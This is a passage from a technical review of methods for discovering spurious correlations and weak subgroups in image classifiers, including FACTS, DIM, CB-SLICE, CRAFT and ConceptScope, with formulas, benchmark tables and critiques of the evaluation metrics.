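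They also applied it to chest X-rays of patients without pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The usual kind of chest X-ray requires a patient well enough to stand. Anterior-posterior X-rays, an alternative to it, made up 38% of the class, 55% of the classifier's errors and 60% of the flagged images. Given an overall error rate of 12.6%, the classifier was wrong on about 18% of the anterior-posterior images and 9% of the others. This gap does not show that the model uses the position itself, because patients who cannot stand also tend to be more ill. The flagging also added little here, since anterior-posterior images were almost as common among the classifier's errors overall.

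Because a direction has only two ends, a single boundary will blend a class's weak groups or find only the largest if the class has several unrelated ones. Jain and colleagues leave separating such groups to future work.

### FACTS: strengthening the bias before slicing

*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) sets a task with several weak groups per class. It calls an attribute spurious if it is easier to learn than the class and most of the images that have it, typically at least 70%, have the same label. A bias-conflicting slice contains the images that have the attribute but a different label, such as chickens in the sky in a dataset where images with sky are usually labelled as aeroplanes. A method receives the images and class labels, but no attribute labels, and has to find every such slice. Because the slices are defined only by the data, a method can get a perfect score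 for finding a slice on which the deployed classifier makes no mistakes.

An ordinary network can memorise the few exceptions in its training data, which makes them hard to tell from other images. FACTS therefore trains a separate network with a heavy penalty on large weights, so that it can learn only a simple rule. Sagawa and colleagues had found that such a penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and FACTS uses this effect. It chooses the penalty at which the probability of the correct label varies most within each class, because this variation suggests that the network is confident on typical images and wrong on exceptions. In the hardest test, this network's training accuracy was 23 percentage points higher on typical images than on exceptions, compared with a difference of 0.1 points for an ordinary network.

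FACTS then fits a mixture model to each class, using CLIP vectors and all of the biased network's class scores. Domino uses only the predicted label instead of the scores.

Yenamandra and colleagues evaluate the result with Precision@10, a measure from the Domino study. For each discovered slice $\hat s_j$, it takes the ten images most likely to belong to the slice and computes the share $P_{10}(s_i,\hat s_j)$ that belong to a known group $s_i$. Each of the $l$ known groups is paired with the discovered slice that fits it best, and the score is the average over the groups:

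$$\text{Precision@10} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \max_j P_{10}(s_i,\hat s_j)$$

| Dataset | Failure directions | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++ (75%) | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++ (90%) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++ (95%) | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The three NICO++ versions have six classes and six contexts, such as grass, water and dim lighting. Each context is paired with one class, which leaves five bias-conflicting slices per class, and the percentages measure how closely the pairs go together. Bell and colleagues had found that the correlation between class and context explained little of how hard NICO++ is as a benchmark. In these versions, however, the accuracy gap between typical images and exceptions widened as the correlation grew, so the context affects the models.

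FACTS and Domino perform similarly on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have at most one such slice per class. On the hardest NICO++ version, using only the biased network's class scores gave 0.58, and adding CLIP vectors raised this to 0.62. Using CLIP vectors with only the predicted label gave 0.38. Most of the gain therefore comes from the biased network, which is not the classifier a developer wants to audit. This network can reveal correlations that a model could come to rely on, but the developer still has to test whether the deployed classifier relies on them.

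### What ten images can hide

Suppose a slice contains 200 images, of which the ten most typical are waterbirds on land and the rest are a mixture of other birds. The slice gets a perfect Precision@10, although only 5% of its images are waterbirds on land. A developer who looks at the top ten will see the problem, but one who retrains on the whole slice, or measures accuracy on it, will be using mostly images from outside that group.

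A high score is also possible when much of the group is missing. On the hardest version of NICO++, Yenamandra and colleagues took as many images from each matched slice as the known group contains. On average, these images included only 34% of the group for FACTS and 15% for Domino.

Using the best match makes the score even more generous. FACTS forms 36 slices per class. If a group makes up 5% of a class, 36 random slices have a 96% chance of including at least one with two or more group members in its top ten, for a score of at least 0.2. A user without group labels cannot tell which of the 36 slices is the best match. Sorting the slices by accuracy helps, and on the hardest NICO++ version it placed nearly all the slices dominated by exceptions at the top. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a study of language-model audits, treats such slices as candidates that must be validated separately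 from the search that produced them.

### DIM: several directions per class

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, return to directions but extract several for each class. Their method, DIM, describes each image by its CLIP vector $x$ and by a second vector $z$, which contains the classifier's loss on the image, its class scores and whether it was correct. A technique called partial least squares then looks for a direction $w$ in CLIP space and a direction $h$ in the second space such that an image's positions along the two rise and fall together as much as possible:

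$$\max_{w,h}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top x)(h^\top z)\big], \qquad \|w\|=\|h\|=1$$

After finding a pair of directions, DIM subtracts what they explain and searches the remainder for the next pair, so each pair captures something different. It then assigns each validation image to the direction on which the image scores highest and reports the groups with the lowest accuracy as biased. Unlike DIM, principal component analysis would not take the classifier's behavior into account.

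The main test uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 20 broad classes of five kinds each. One network correctly classified 54.6% of aquatic mammals, but only 34% of the beavers and 37% of the whales. A kind counts as weak if its accuracy is below the class median. Two kinds in five are weak, so random guessing would be right about 40% of the time. DIM did moderately well, identifying 57.5% of the weak kinds. The two older methods, failure directions and Domino, did about as well as chance, at 45.0% and 35.0%. A version using principal components identified 52.5% without information about the classifier's behaviour, so that information added only five points.

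A classifier can struggle with beavers without having learned a spurious feature. DIM's results on Hard ImageNet bear more directly on learned bias, but that dataset has no labelled groups to check them against. For the class "balance beam", DIM marked two groups as biased, one showing children playing and the other showing women's uneven-bars events. ChatGPT wrote these descriptions by summarising the texts of web images that resembled each group's direction.

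### CB-SLICE and the concept bottleneck

A separate captioning or language model can describe a slice accurately without identifying what caused the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., ICML 2026) avoids this problem by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as "black bill" or "lake", and then computes the class from those predictions alone. A researcher can overwrite one concept and see how the class changes.

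CB-SLICE starts from misclassified validation images. For each concept *i*, it calculates how much the class probabilities should change if a researcher fixed the concept as absent or present:

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D\big(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\big) + \hat c_i\, D\big(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, $\hat y$ is the set of class probabilities, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For each class, CB-SLICE keeps the ten concepts with the highest average score.

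This formula gives little weight to confident mistakes. Suppose the network wrongly predicts "medium size", and that setting the concept to absent changes the class probabilities by 3 while setting it to present changes nothing. If the network was 60% confident, the score is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, but if it was 99% confident, the score is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. A concept that the network gets confidently wrong could therefore be dropped before the clustering starts.

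CB-SLICE then fits a mixture model to the network's scores for the remaining concepts, with extra terms that favour slices whose images share both true and predicted concepts. To explain a slice, it overwrites concepts again and finds those that most affect whether an image belongs to the slice. Each of these concepts becomes a keyword, marked as present or absent and as correctly or wrongly predicted.

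In one slice, the network had misclassified landbirds over water as waterbirds. The older methods, Bias-to-Text and Domino, returned background words such as "beach" and "ocean". CB-SLICE returned wrongly predicted concepts, including "medium size". About 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized in the dataset are waterbirds. The network classified about 80% of landbirds over water correctly, so the background alone does not explain the errors. For a slice of women in CelebA, Bias-to-Text returned "native" and Domino returned "man".

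The bottleneck guarantees only that the predicted class depends on the concept predictions. An ordinary image network predicts the concepts, and it could have learned to predict "medium size" from the water behind the bird.

The table compares Domino and CB-SLICE on the same bottleneck models. Purity is the share of the whole matched slice that belongs to the known group. MetaShift contains images of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. MNIST-Sum's task is to add two handwritten digits.

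| Dataset | Domino, Precision@10 | Domino, purity | CB-SLICE, Precision@10 | CB-SLICE, purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.41 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

On MetaShift, CB-SLICE and Domino have similar Precision@10 scores, but Domino's slices are less than half as pure. This is partly because CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified images, while Domino clusters all images. In the Waterbirds validation set, the two known groups make up 5% of the images but, judging by the reported accuracies, about half of the errors. Sorting the errors by true class, without clustering, would give an average purity of about 0.53. CB-SLICE does better, at 0.76, but Konforti and colleagues did not compare it with this baseline, which is similar to the one that beat Domino on correlation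 slices.

The method also needs a list of concepts and labels for them. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues used 112 bird attributes and added "bamboo forest", "forest", "lake" and "ocean", so the background cue was on the list before the search began. For MetaShift, CLIP supplied the concept labels, which brings back the dependence on an outside model.

Bottleneck models also did worse than an ordinary network on the weak groups. The ordinary network correctly classified 75.0% of waterbirds on land, while the two bottleneck versions got 63.6% and 47.7% right. For dogs indoors, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 42.0% and 48.0%. The explanations therefore apply to the bottleneck model, and a slice it fails on may be a smaller problem, or none, for the ordinary classifier.

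### A test on chest X-rays

In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and technical metadata. They deliberately introduced three kinds of fault into small classifiers. One classifier, for pneumothorax, was trained on data in which medical devices were correlated with the absence of the disease. Another, for enlarged hearts, was trained on data with very few side views of patients with the condition. A third, for any abnormality, was trained on data in which 30% of the positive frontal images were mislabeled.

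For each fault, they drew a hundred samples, each with 1,000 training images and 300 test images. They clustered vectors made from the image, the report, the metadata or a combination of these, and recorded the highest Precision@10 among at most five slices. The last row of the table, which uses no slicing, gives the share of all misclassified images that belonged to the planted group.

| Information used | Correlation | Rare view | Wrong labels |
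|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| No slicing | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

For the correlation, the case closest to a learned bias, slicing by image raised the score by less than 0.1, even though Liu and colleagues used the known answer to pick the best slice. The metadata include whether an X-ray is a side view, which makes the 0.909 for metadata less impressive. With wrong labels, slicing by image did no better than taking all the errors, and metadata alone produced no valid slice in more than half of the runs. The words that distinguished each slice were more useful, and included "tube" and "line" for the devices and "portable" for the mislabelled frontal images, which often come from portable machines.

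In the wrong-label test, raising the planted group's share of the test set from 20% to 30% improved the scores for every kind of input. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes more generally that statistical analysis may miss a failure if the evaluation data contain few examples of it.

In medicine, slicing is most useful when the metadata omit the cause of a failure. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) added two artificial marks to medical images and treated only one as known. Splitting the images by the known mark missed the much larger accuracy gaps that the other mark caused, but subgroup discovery found those gaps without labels for either mark. One discovered group matched neither mark, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that such groups may mean nothing to a clinician. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points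 out that clustering a network's own activations can miss failures caused by differences in how an image was taken, because training pushes networks to ignore those differences.

### Measuring coherence without labels

Precision@10 and purity both need labelled groups, so a coherent slice that nobody has labelled doesn't count toward either score. Incoherent slices are a common problem, and *FailureAtlas* (2025) attributes them to vectors, such as CLIP's, that mix several properties together. Some newer methods avoid this problem by tagging the images with attributes and forming slices from the tags, but they can find only slices that the tags describe.

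Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a measure of coherence that needs no group labels. They link each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP space, setting $q_{ij}=1$ if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice $S$ is the average number of neighbours that an image in the slice has within the slice:

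$$MC(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij}$$

If a slice of four images contains six such links, its compactness is 6/4 = 1.5. Larger slices can contain more links, so comparisons have to use slices of equal size.

Compactness rose every time Yu and colleagues narrowed a group by hair colour or gender. For samples of 150 images, it was 0.07 for the whole CelebA dataset and 0.17 for men. Variance, the spread of the vectors around their average, is a more obvious measure, but it can be higher for a narrower group. In CelebA, it is 39.6 for blond men and 36.2 for blond people as a whole.

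Their search method, MCSD, looks directly for images that have both high error and many links to each other. On 886 test settings from the Domino project, it had a higher Precision@10 than Domino for all three causes of error slices, including 0.47 against 0.36 on correlation slices. Among CelebA portraits of people who are not blond, it found a slice of women in vintage-style photographs. The classifier was right on 75.7% of this slice, compared with 98.2% of the whole class. Measures based on the usual hair and gender labels would not count this slice as a successful discovery.

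MCSD's high compactness is weak evidence in its favour, because the method optimises that quantity. Comparing how compactness and Precision@10 rank methods is a better check. The two metrics ranked the study's four methods in the same order for rare groups and wrong labels. For correlation slices, compactness put an older method called Spotlight above Domino, while Precision@10 put Domino first. Compactness also depends on CLIP to decide which images are neighbours, so a slice whose images share only a slight blur may look incoherent even if the blur causes every error in it.

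## Extracting concepts from a network's activations without labels

Slice discovery usually groups images by their CLIP vectors, so it can miss a pattern that affects the classifier but hardly changes the CLIP vector. Unsupervised concept discovery instead searches the classifier's own activations for concept vectors, which are directions that each represent a recurring visual pattern, such as rippled water or a bird's bill. Nobody has to list the patterns in advance or label images for them. A person names each vector after looking at the parts of photographs that activate it most. These vectors are now fairly easy to extract, but it is harder to decide which of them represent spurious features that the classifier depends on.

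### Clustering image segments

A 2018 method called TCAV could test whether a concept influenced a classifier's prediction of a class, but the user had to think of the concept and supply example images. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement with a method called ACE. ACE takes 50 training photographs of one class and cuts each up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from bits of texture to whole objects. It resizes each segment, fills the rest of the frame with grey, and records the activations in a late layer of the classifier. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the segments into 25 groups with similar activations. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group, drops groups that come from only one or a few photographs, and treats each remaining group as a concept.

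ACE ranks the concepts by their TCAV score, the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards the concept. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to 100 ImageNet classes. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, but it was not important to the network. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked. Counting what appears in the photographs would have picked out the asphalt as well as the jerseys.

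They also pasted segments of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, and jerseys seemed to be enough for it to predict "basketball". The jersey collages show a cue without its object, like the photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds, but look much less natural.

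When shown six segments, thirty participants identified the one that didn't belong 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled ones. They agreed less on names, with an average of 56% describing a concept with the most common word or a synonym. ACE also returned near-duplicates, such as wavy, calm and shiny ocean. Its clean-up step can also remove real biases, because it may discard a cue that appears in only two or three of the 50 photographs.

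### Factorising activations

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) replaced the clusters with a factorisation, which the review in *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes as the other main approach. They objected that the grey filling around ACE's segments can distort the activations, and that each segment can belong to only one cluster. They used rectangular crops instead of segments, because many networks are trained on crops. They took the crops from all images that the network assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly, because correctly classified images alone could hide a bias.

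The activations of the crops form a table $A$ with one row per crop and one column per neural feature. CRAFT approximates it by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

$$(U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac12 \big\| A - U W^\top \big\|_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept one crop contains. The method minimises half the sum of the squared differences between the real and reconstructed activations. The researcher chooses the number of concepts.

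In an invented network with three neural features, "water" is the vector (2, 0, 1) and "feathers" is (0, 3, 1). A crop with coefficients of 0.5 for water and 1 for feathers has the activations 0.5 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (1, 3, 1.5). The crop contains both concepts, whereas clustering would assign it to only one. Concepts can only add to each other, whereas the principal components that Neuhaus and colleagues used can also cancel each other. The factorisation is generally not unique, so the same activations can yield different sets of concepts.

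To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies their coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, runs the altered activations through the rest of the network, and measures how much of the variation in the output each concept causes. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

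Fel and colleagues also tested whether the concepts help people predict a model's answers on new images. In a standard test of bias detection, which uses a model that separates huskies from wolves, participants in the last session were right 95.5% of the time with CRAFT, 72.7% with ACE and 62.9% without explanations. CRAFT did not help with a model that separated two species of fox, where its users scored 49.4% and participants without explanations scored 58.8%.

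CRAFT's concepts for "chain saw" appear to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. A person still has to sort these into core and spurious features. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this step by training a new classifier on a sample that balances the classes within every concept. On Waterbirds, one of its concepts looks like trees or bamboo and another looks like water. But the concepts come from a separate network trained without labels, not from the classifier under test.

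### A gradient probe on misclassified images

In May 2026, Vitry and colleagues proposed a way to pick out the spurious concepts automatically. They use CRAFT's factorisation for each class, then examine the classifier's mistakes on held-out images, which need class labels but no labels for possible cues.

A waterbird that the classifier calls a landbird is a false negative for the class "waterbird". It still has a waterbird's bill and feet, so what is missing is more likely to be the water. A landbird that the classifier calls a waterbird is a false positive. It lacks those body parts, so water may have caused the error. Vitry and colleagues therefore measure which concepts would have to appear or disappear for the classifier to correct itself:

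$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L\big(h(a), y\big)$$

Here $a$ is the image's activations, $h$ is the part of the network that turns them into class scores, $L$ is the error on the correct label $y$, and $d$ is the size of the step. Unlike training, this probe uses gradients to change the activations and leaves the weights fixed. The program sets any negative activations to zero, then recomputes the concept coefficients. It counts a concept as active if its coefficient is above zero.

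The false-negative term, $E_{FN}$, is the share of false negatives in which the concept is active after the probe minus the share in which it was active before. The false-positive term, $E_{FP}$, is the share of false positives in which it was active before minus the share after. The bias score is their average:

$$S = \tfrac12\,(E_{FN} + E_{FP})$$

Suppose there are 50 false negatives and 40 false positives for "waterbird". The water concept is active in 10 of the false negatives before the probe and 40 after it, so the false-negative term is 30/50 = 0.60. It is active in 36 of the false positives before the probe and 8 after it, so the false-positive term is 28/40 = 0.70. The table compares the water concept with a concept for the bill.

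| Concept | Active in 50 false negatives | Active in 40 false positives | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 10 before, 40 after | 36 before, 8 after | 0.65 |
| Bill | 42 before, 46 after | 6 before, 4 after | 0.065 |

Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as a bias if its score is above 0.55, so this rule selects water and not the bill.

The score depends heavily on the assumption that misclassified waterbirds still show their core features. With two classes and scores that are weighted sums of the activations, the probe adds

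$$d\,(1-p_y)\,(w_y - w_{\text{other}})$$

to the activations, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and the $w$ are the weights of the two classes. The direction is the same for every image with the same correct label. It favours whatever the weights count as evidence for that class, including the bill. The bill gets a low score only because most of the false negatives already show it. If the classifier missed waterbirds because their heads were hidden, and also mistook landbirds with similar bills for waterbirds, the bill could score as high as the water.

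### Checking the bias score against known cues

On Waterbirds, outlines of the birds show how much of each image patch is background. For each concept, Vitry and colleagues measured the background share of the patches that activated it most. They consistently found a concept made up almost entirely of background, and concepts with bias scores above 0.55 averaged more than 80% background. They chose the 0.55 threshold from these results, so the high background share above it is not an independent test of the score. A user looking for an unknown bias has no such results to set a threshold with. On handwritten digits, where each digit usually had its own colour, the score had to reach about 0.7 before concepts reliably corresponded to colour.

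The researchers then compared the activity of each concept with the datasets' labels for background and gender. The table gives the average absolute value of the statistically significant correlations.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Selected concepts per model | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Selected concepts: share with a significant correlation | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Other concepts: share with a significant correlation | 79.0% | 76.8% |
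| Selected concepts: mean correlation | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Other concepts: mean correlation | 0.154 | 0.124 |

A significant correlation means little here, because more than three quarters of the other concepts have one too. The strength of the correlation separates the two groups clearly on Waterbirds but only slightly on CelebA.

An image-labelling model described the selected Waterbirds patches with words such as "bamboo" and "wave". For CelebA, it returned "hair", "lip", "eyebrow" and words for dark backgrounds. Vitry and colleagues explain that gender shows in many parts of a face, so no single patch can represent it. One of the concepts selected for "not blond" shows only dark hair. They believe this concept encodes a bias, though they say it is unclear which aspect of the hair is involved. But hair colour is the core feature in this task, so the concept could instead be a core feature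 with a high score.

The strongest evidence comes from suppressing the selected concepts. The program subtracts their contributions from an image's activations, scales the result back to its original length, and runs the rest of the classifier without retraining it. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA, it rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random suppression gave 45.4%, but with a standard error of 17.9 points, so the comparison is inconclusive. Retraining with groups named by Bias-to-Text keywords had reached about 90% on both datasets. The selected concepts therefore seem either to capture only part of each bias or to carry useful information that the classifier loses when they are suppressed.

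Vitry and colleagues also trained digit classifiers on data in which colour was random. In these unbiased models, no concept scored above 0.7, and the score had no strong relationship with colour. They conclude that the method does not detect biases that aren't there. But at the threshold of 0.55, it selected an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per model, depending on the held-out images, and these concepts had almost no correlation with colour. Suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%. A developer who applied the published threshold to an unbiased model could therefore mistake such concepts for biases and make the model worse by suppressing them.

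Suppression did not help the biased digit models either. Their worst-group accuracy fell from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%. The researchers suspect that colour and shape share directions in these small networks.

Some concepts appeared in only some of the ten runs. Autumn leaves came up in about half of the Waterbirds runs and coastlines in about a fifth, perhaps because the networks had learned slightly different things. Like other error-based methods, this one needs counterexamples. When they are scarce, Vitry and colleagues recommend finding images that make the classifier fail.

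### Reading connections between concepts

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for biases in vision transformers without using the models' mistakes. They train a second model, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the transformer's internal computation from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, which *ConceptScope* (2025) uses to find biases in datasets. Chen and colleagues treat each transcoder feature as a concept, and call the concepts and the connections between them a concept circuit.

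The strength of the connection from concept $s$ to a concept $t$ in a later layer is

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} D_{s,l},\; E_t \Big\rangle$$

where $D_{s,l}$ is the vector that concept $s$ contributes to layer $l$, and $E_t$ is the pattern that activates concept $t$. The sum covers the layers between the two. This number depends only on the transcoder's weights, so it is the same for every image.

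To search for biases in a class, Chen and colleagues find the late concept with the most influence on the class score. They then look for earlier concepts that are strongly connected to it but rarely active at the same time in photographs of the class. They consider these concepts spurious because the model relies on them even though they seldom occur with the object. They present results for two classes, finding graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird".

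They check these two findings against an earlier study by Neuhaus and colleagues, which had reported the same cues. The agreement is encouraging because the earlier study used a different method and a different kind of network. But two successful examples do not show how often their method reports a cue that does not matter, or how many cues it misses.

The rule will also tend to miss the most common cues. Jerseys appeared in 48 of 50 basketball photographs, so a jersey concept with a strong connection to "basketball" would be active in most photographs of the class. The rule would then label it "causal", Chen and colleagues' term for concepts that are both influential and frequent.

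A search for concepts that are strongly connected but rarely active together favours the pairs whose connection weights are least trustworthy. Chen and colleagues point out that unrelated concepts can have large weights because they share the same internal channels, so they multiply each weight by how often the two concepts are active together. This correction helps to find concepts that matter. When they replaced ten influential concepts per class with their average values, the accuracy of a transformer trained on ImageNet labels fell from 70% to 44% if they chose the ten by corrected weight, to 60% if they used raw weight, and to 66% if they chose at random.

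A second experiment shows that the concepts can help repair a bias that is already known. Chen and colleagues took a bird classifier built on CLIP and identified the concepts it used on training images with water backgrounds and on those with land backgrounds. They then neutralised every concept not common to both sets. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. They do not give results for birds on water. The procedure sorts the images by background from the start, so it does not test whether the concepts can reveal an unknown bias.

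### Concepts written as phrases

A concept vector still needs a name. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, start from names instead. A vision-language model writes 16 descriptions of each unlabelled image, and CLIP scores each description by how well it fits its own image compared with the others in a batch. For a description $c$ of image $x$, the score is

$$R(c,x) = \log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(c,x)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{x'} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(c,x')/\tau\big)}$$

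where $\tau = 0.07$ controls how much small differences in similarity count. In an invented batch of three images, a description with a similarity of 0.35 to its own image and 0.28 and 0.21 to the others gets the logarithm of 0.67. A vague description with a similarity of 0.30 to all three gets the logarithm of one third. Training then makes the model more likely to write descriptions like the higher-scoring ones. After ten rounds on unlabelled nature photographs, Xiang and colleagues used the model on other kinds of images without further training.

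One test used 29,967 photographs of skin lesions. Many of the benign lesions had coloured patches beside them, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. The model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although it had received no information about the patches. Filtering the images with these concepts found 83.4% of the images with patches (recall), and 95.5% of the images selected had patches (precision).

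These figures overstate what the method can do without labels. To choose the concepts for the filter, the researchers ranked the groups of phrases by how well each predicted which images came from the collection with patches, and kept the top ten. The phrases needed no labels, but the selection used the same group labels as the evaluation. A user who did not know about the patches would have had to notice them in a longer list.

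Xiang and colleagues then removed the 6,463 selected images and retrained the classifier. To test directly how much each classifier depended on patches, they pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions that it had recognised correctly and counted how often its answer changed to benign. The rate fell from 74.9% to 59.9% after retraining, so most of the problem remained. If the precision and recall hold for the training images, about 1,200 of the remaining images still contained patches.

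Ten volunteers preferred the trained model's phrases to the untrained version's 96.4% of the time. But they were told to treat any information about the background as low quality, so this result does not show whether the method is good at finding spurious cues.

### When a concept vector stands for something else

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, raise a more general objection. A vector that seems to represent a horse may partly represent the pasture around it. They studied vectors obtained from labelled images by training a simple classifier, called a probe, for each of 148 kinds of object. Each probe learned to separate the activations of 50 images with the object from those of 50 images without it.

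For each object, they then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it. They used these as the positive examples for a second probe, which was therefore trained without any real examples of the object. On average, the second probe still recognised the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the original and 50% for guessing. The cosine similarity between the two probes' vectors averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for a sink and a toilet, which often appear in the same rooms. In a related test, replacing the backgrounds with random ones lowered the accuracy of standard probes from 82.9% to 55.1%. Part of this drop may be because objects look odd on random backgrounds, but the vectors evidently encoded a good deal of information about the background.

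ACE and CRAFT don't start from an intended concept, so their vectors cannot miss one in the same way. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that researchers tend to examine unsupervised vectors more closely because they have to work out what each one means. But they can still give a vector the wrong name. If a vector's strongest patches show long blond hair, it might represent length, colour or texture, and the patches alone are not enough to tell which.

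Factorisation can also merge a core feature with a spurious one. If two patterns always appear together in the same proportion, one vector reconstructs them as well as two would. CRAFT can only separate a duck from the water beneath it if some crops show one without the other. Small crops make such separation more likely for backgrounds, but they do not help with hair length and hair colour, which occupy the same pixels.

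*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes similar problems in networks that learn their own concepts during training. One system trained on dashboard-camera images learned mainly background features as concepts and ignored more important ones, such as red lights.

A mixed vector can still help a developer find a bias, since a concept that combines ducks and water at least draws attention to the water. It is a bigger problem for repair, because suppressing the vector also removes evidence of the duck. It also makes importance scores hard to interpret, because either part could be responsible for a high score.

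## Finding biases when the test images contain no exceptions

Searching through a classifier's mistakes cannot reveal a bias that causes no mistakes on the test images. There is still evidence of the bias in the training data, where water and waterbirds appear together unusually often, and in the weights the classifier learned from that data. Counting cues in the training images shows which biases the classifier could have learned, and the weights can show which ones it did learn, but only if they can be translated into concepts a person would recognise.

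### A long list of concepts from a sparse autoencoder

*ConceptScope*, from October 2025, works on the training data. It gets its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few items from a very long list. The encoder turns the vector $z$ into a much longer vector $f(z)$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $z$ from it:

$$f(z) = \max\big(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}^\top z\big), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}^\top f(z), \qquad \text{loss} = \|z-\hat z\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(z)\|_1$$

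The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large entries in $f(z)$, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry is called a latent and has its own concept vector in the decoder. A patch from a photograph of a turtle on a beach might have a value of 0.9 for a latent for sand, 0.6 for one for shells, and zero for almost all the others.

The activations come from CLIP, not from a classifier under test. CLIP cuts each image into 256 patches and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch, plus one for the whole image. The autoencoder has 32,768 latents and was trained on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images without their labels. Its developers then dropped latents that never became strongly active and latents that were active in too many images to interpret easily, which left 3,103. This filtering could remove a property that most photographs share,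 such as a blurred background. GPT-4o named each remaining latent from its five strongest images, at a total cost of about $7. The names are only for human readers, and the later steps don't use them.

### Separating the object from its surroundings

For each class, ConceptScope sorts the concepts into "target" concepts, which roughly correspond to core features, and "context" concepts. It does this by hiding parts of images. For each of 128 training images of the class, it uses CLIP to measure how similar the class name is to three versions of the image: the full image ($p_{\text{full}}$), the image with the concept's patches hidden ($p_{\text{hidden}}$), and those patches alone ($p_{\text{only}}$). Necessity and sufficiency are averages over the 128 images:

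$$\text{necessity} = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{p_{\text{full}}}{p_{\text{hidden}}}\right), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{p_{\text{only}}}{p_{\text{full}}}\right)$$

Necessity is high if the image fits the class name less well once the concept is hidden. Sufficiency is high if the concept alone fits the name about as well as the whole image does. In an example for "freight car", the similarity to the class name was 0.25 for the full image, 0.20 without the regions for the concept "freight train", and 0.27 with only those regions. Necessity is therefore 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25, sufficiency is 0.27 / 0.25 = 1.08, and their average is about 1.17. Hiding the concept "graffiti" hardly changed the similarity, and showing only the graffiti lowered it. A concept counts as a target concept if its average is above a threshold for the class, so "freight train" is a target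 concept and "graffiti" is context.

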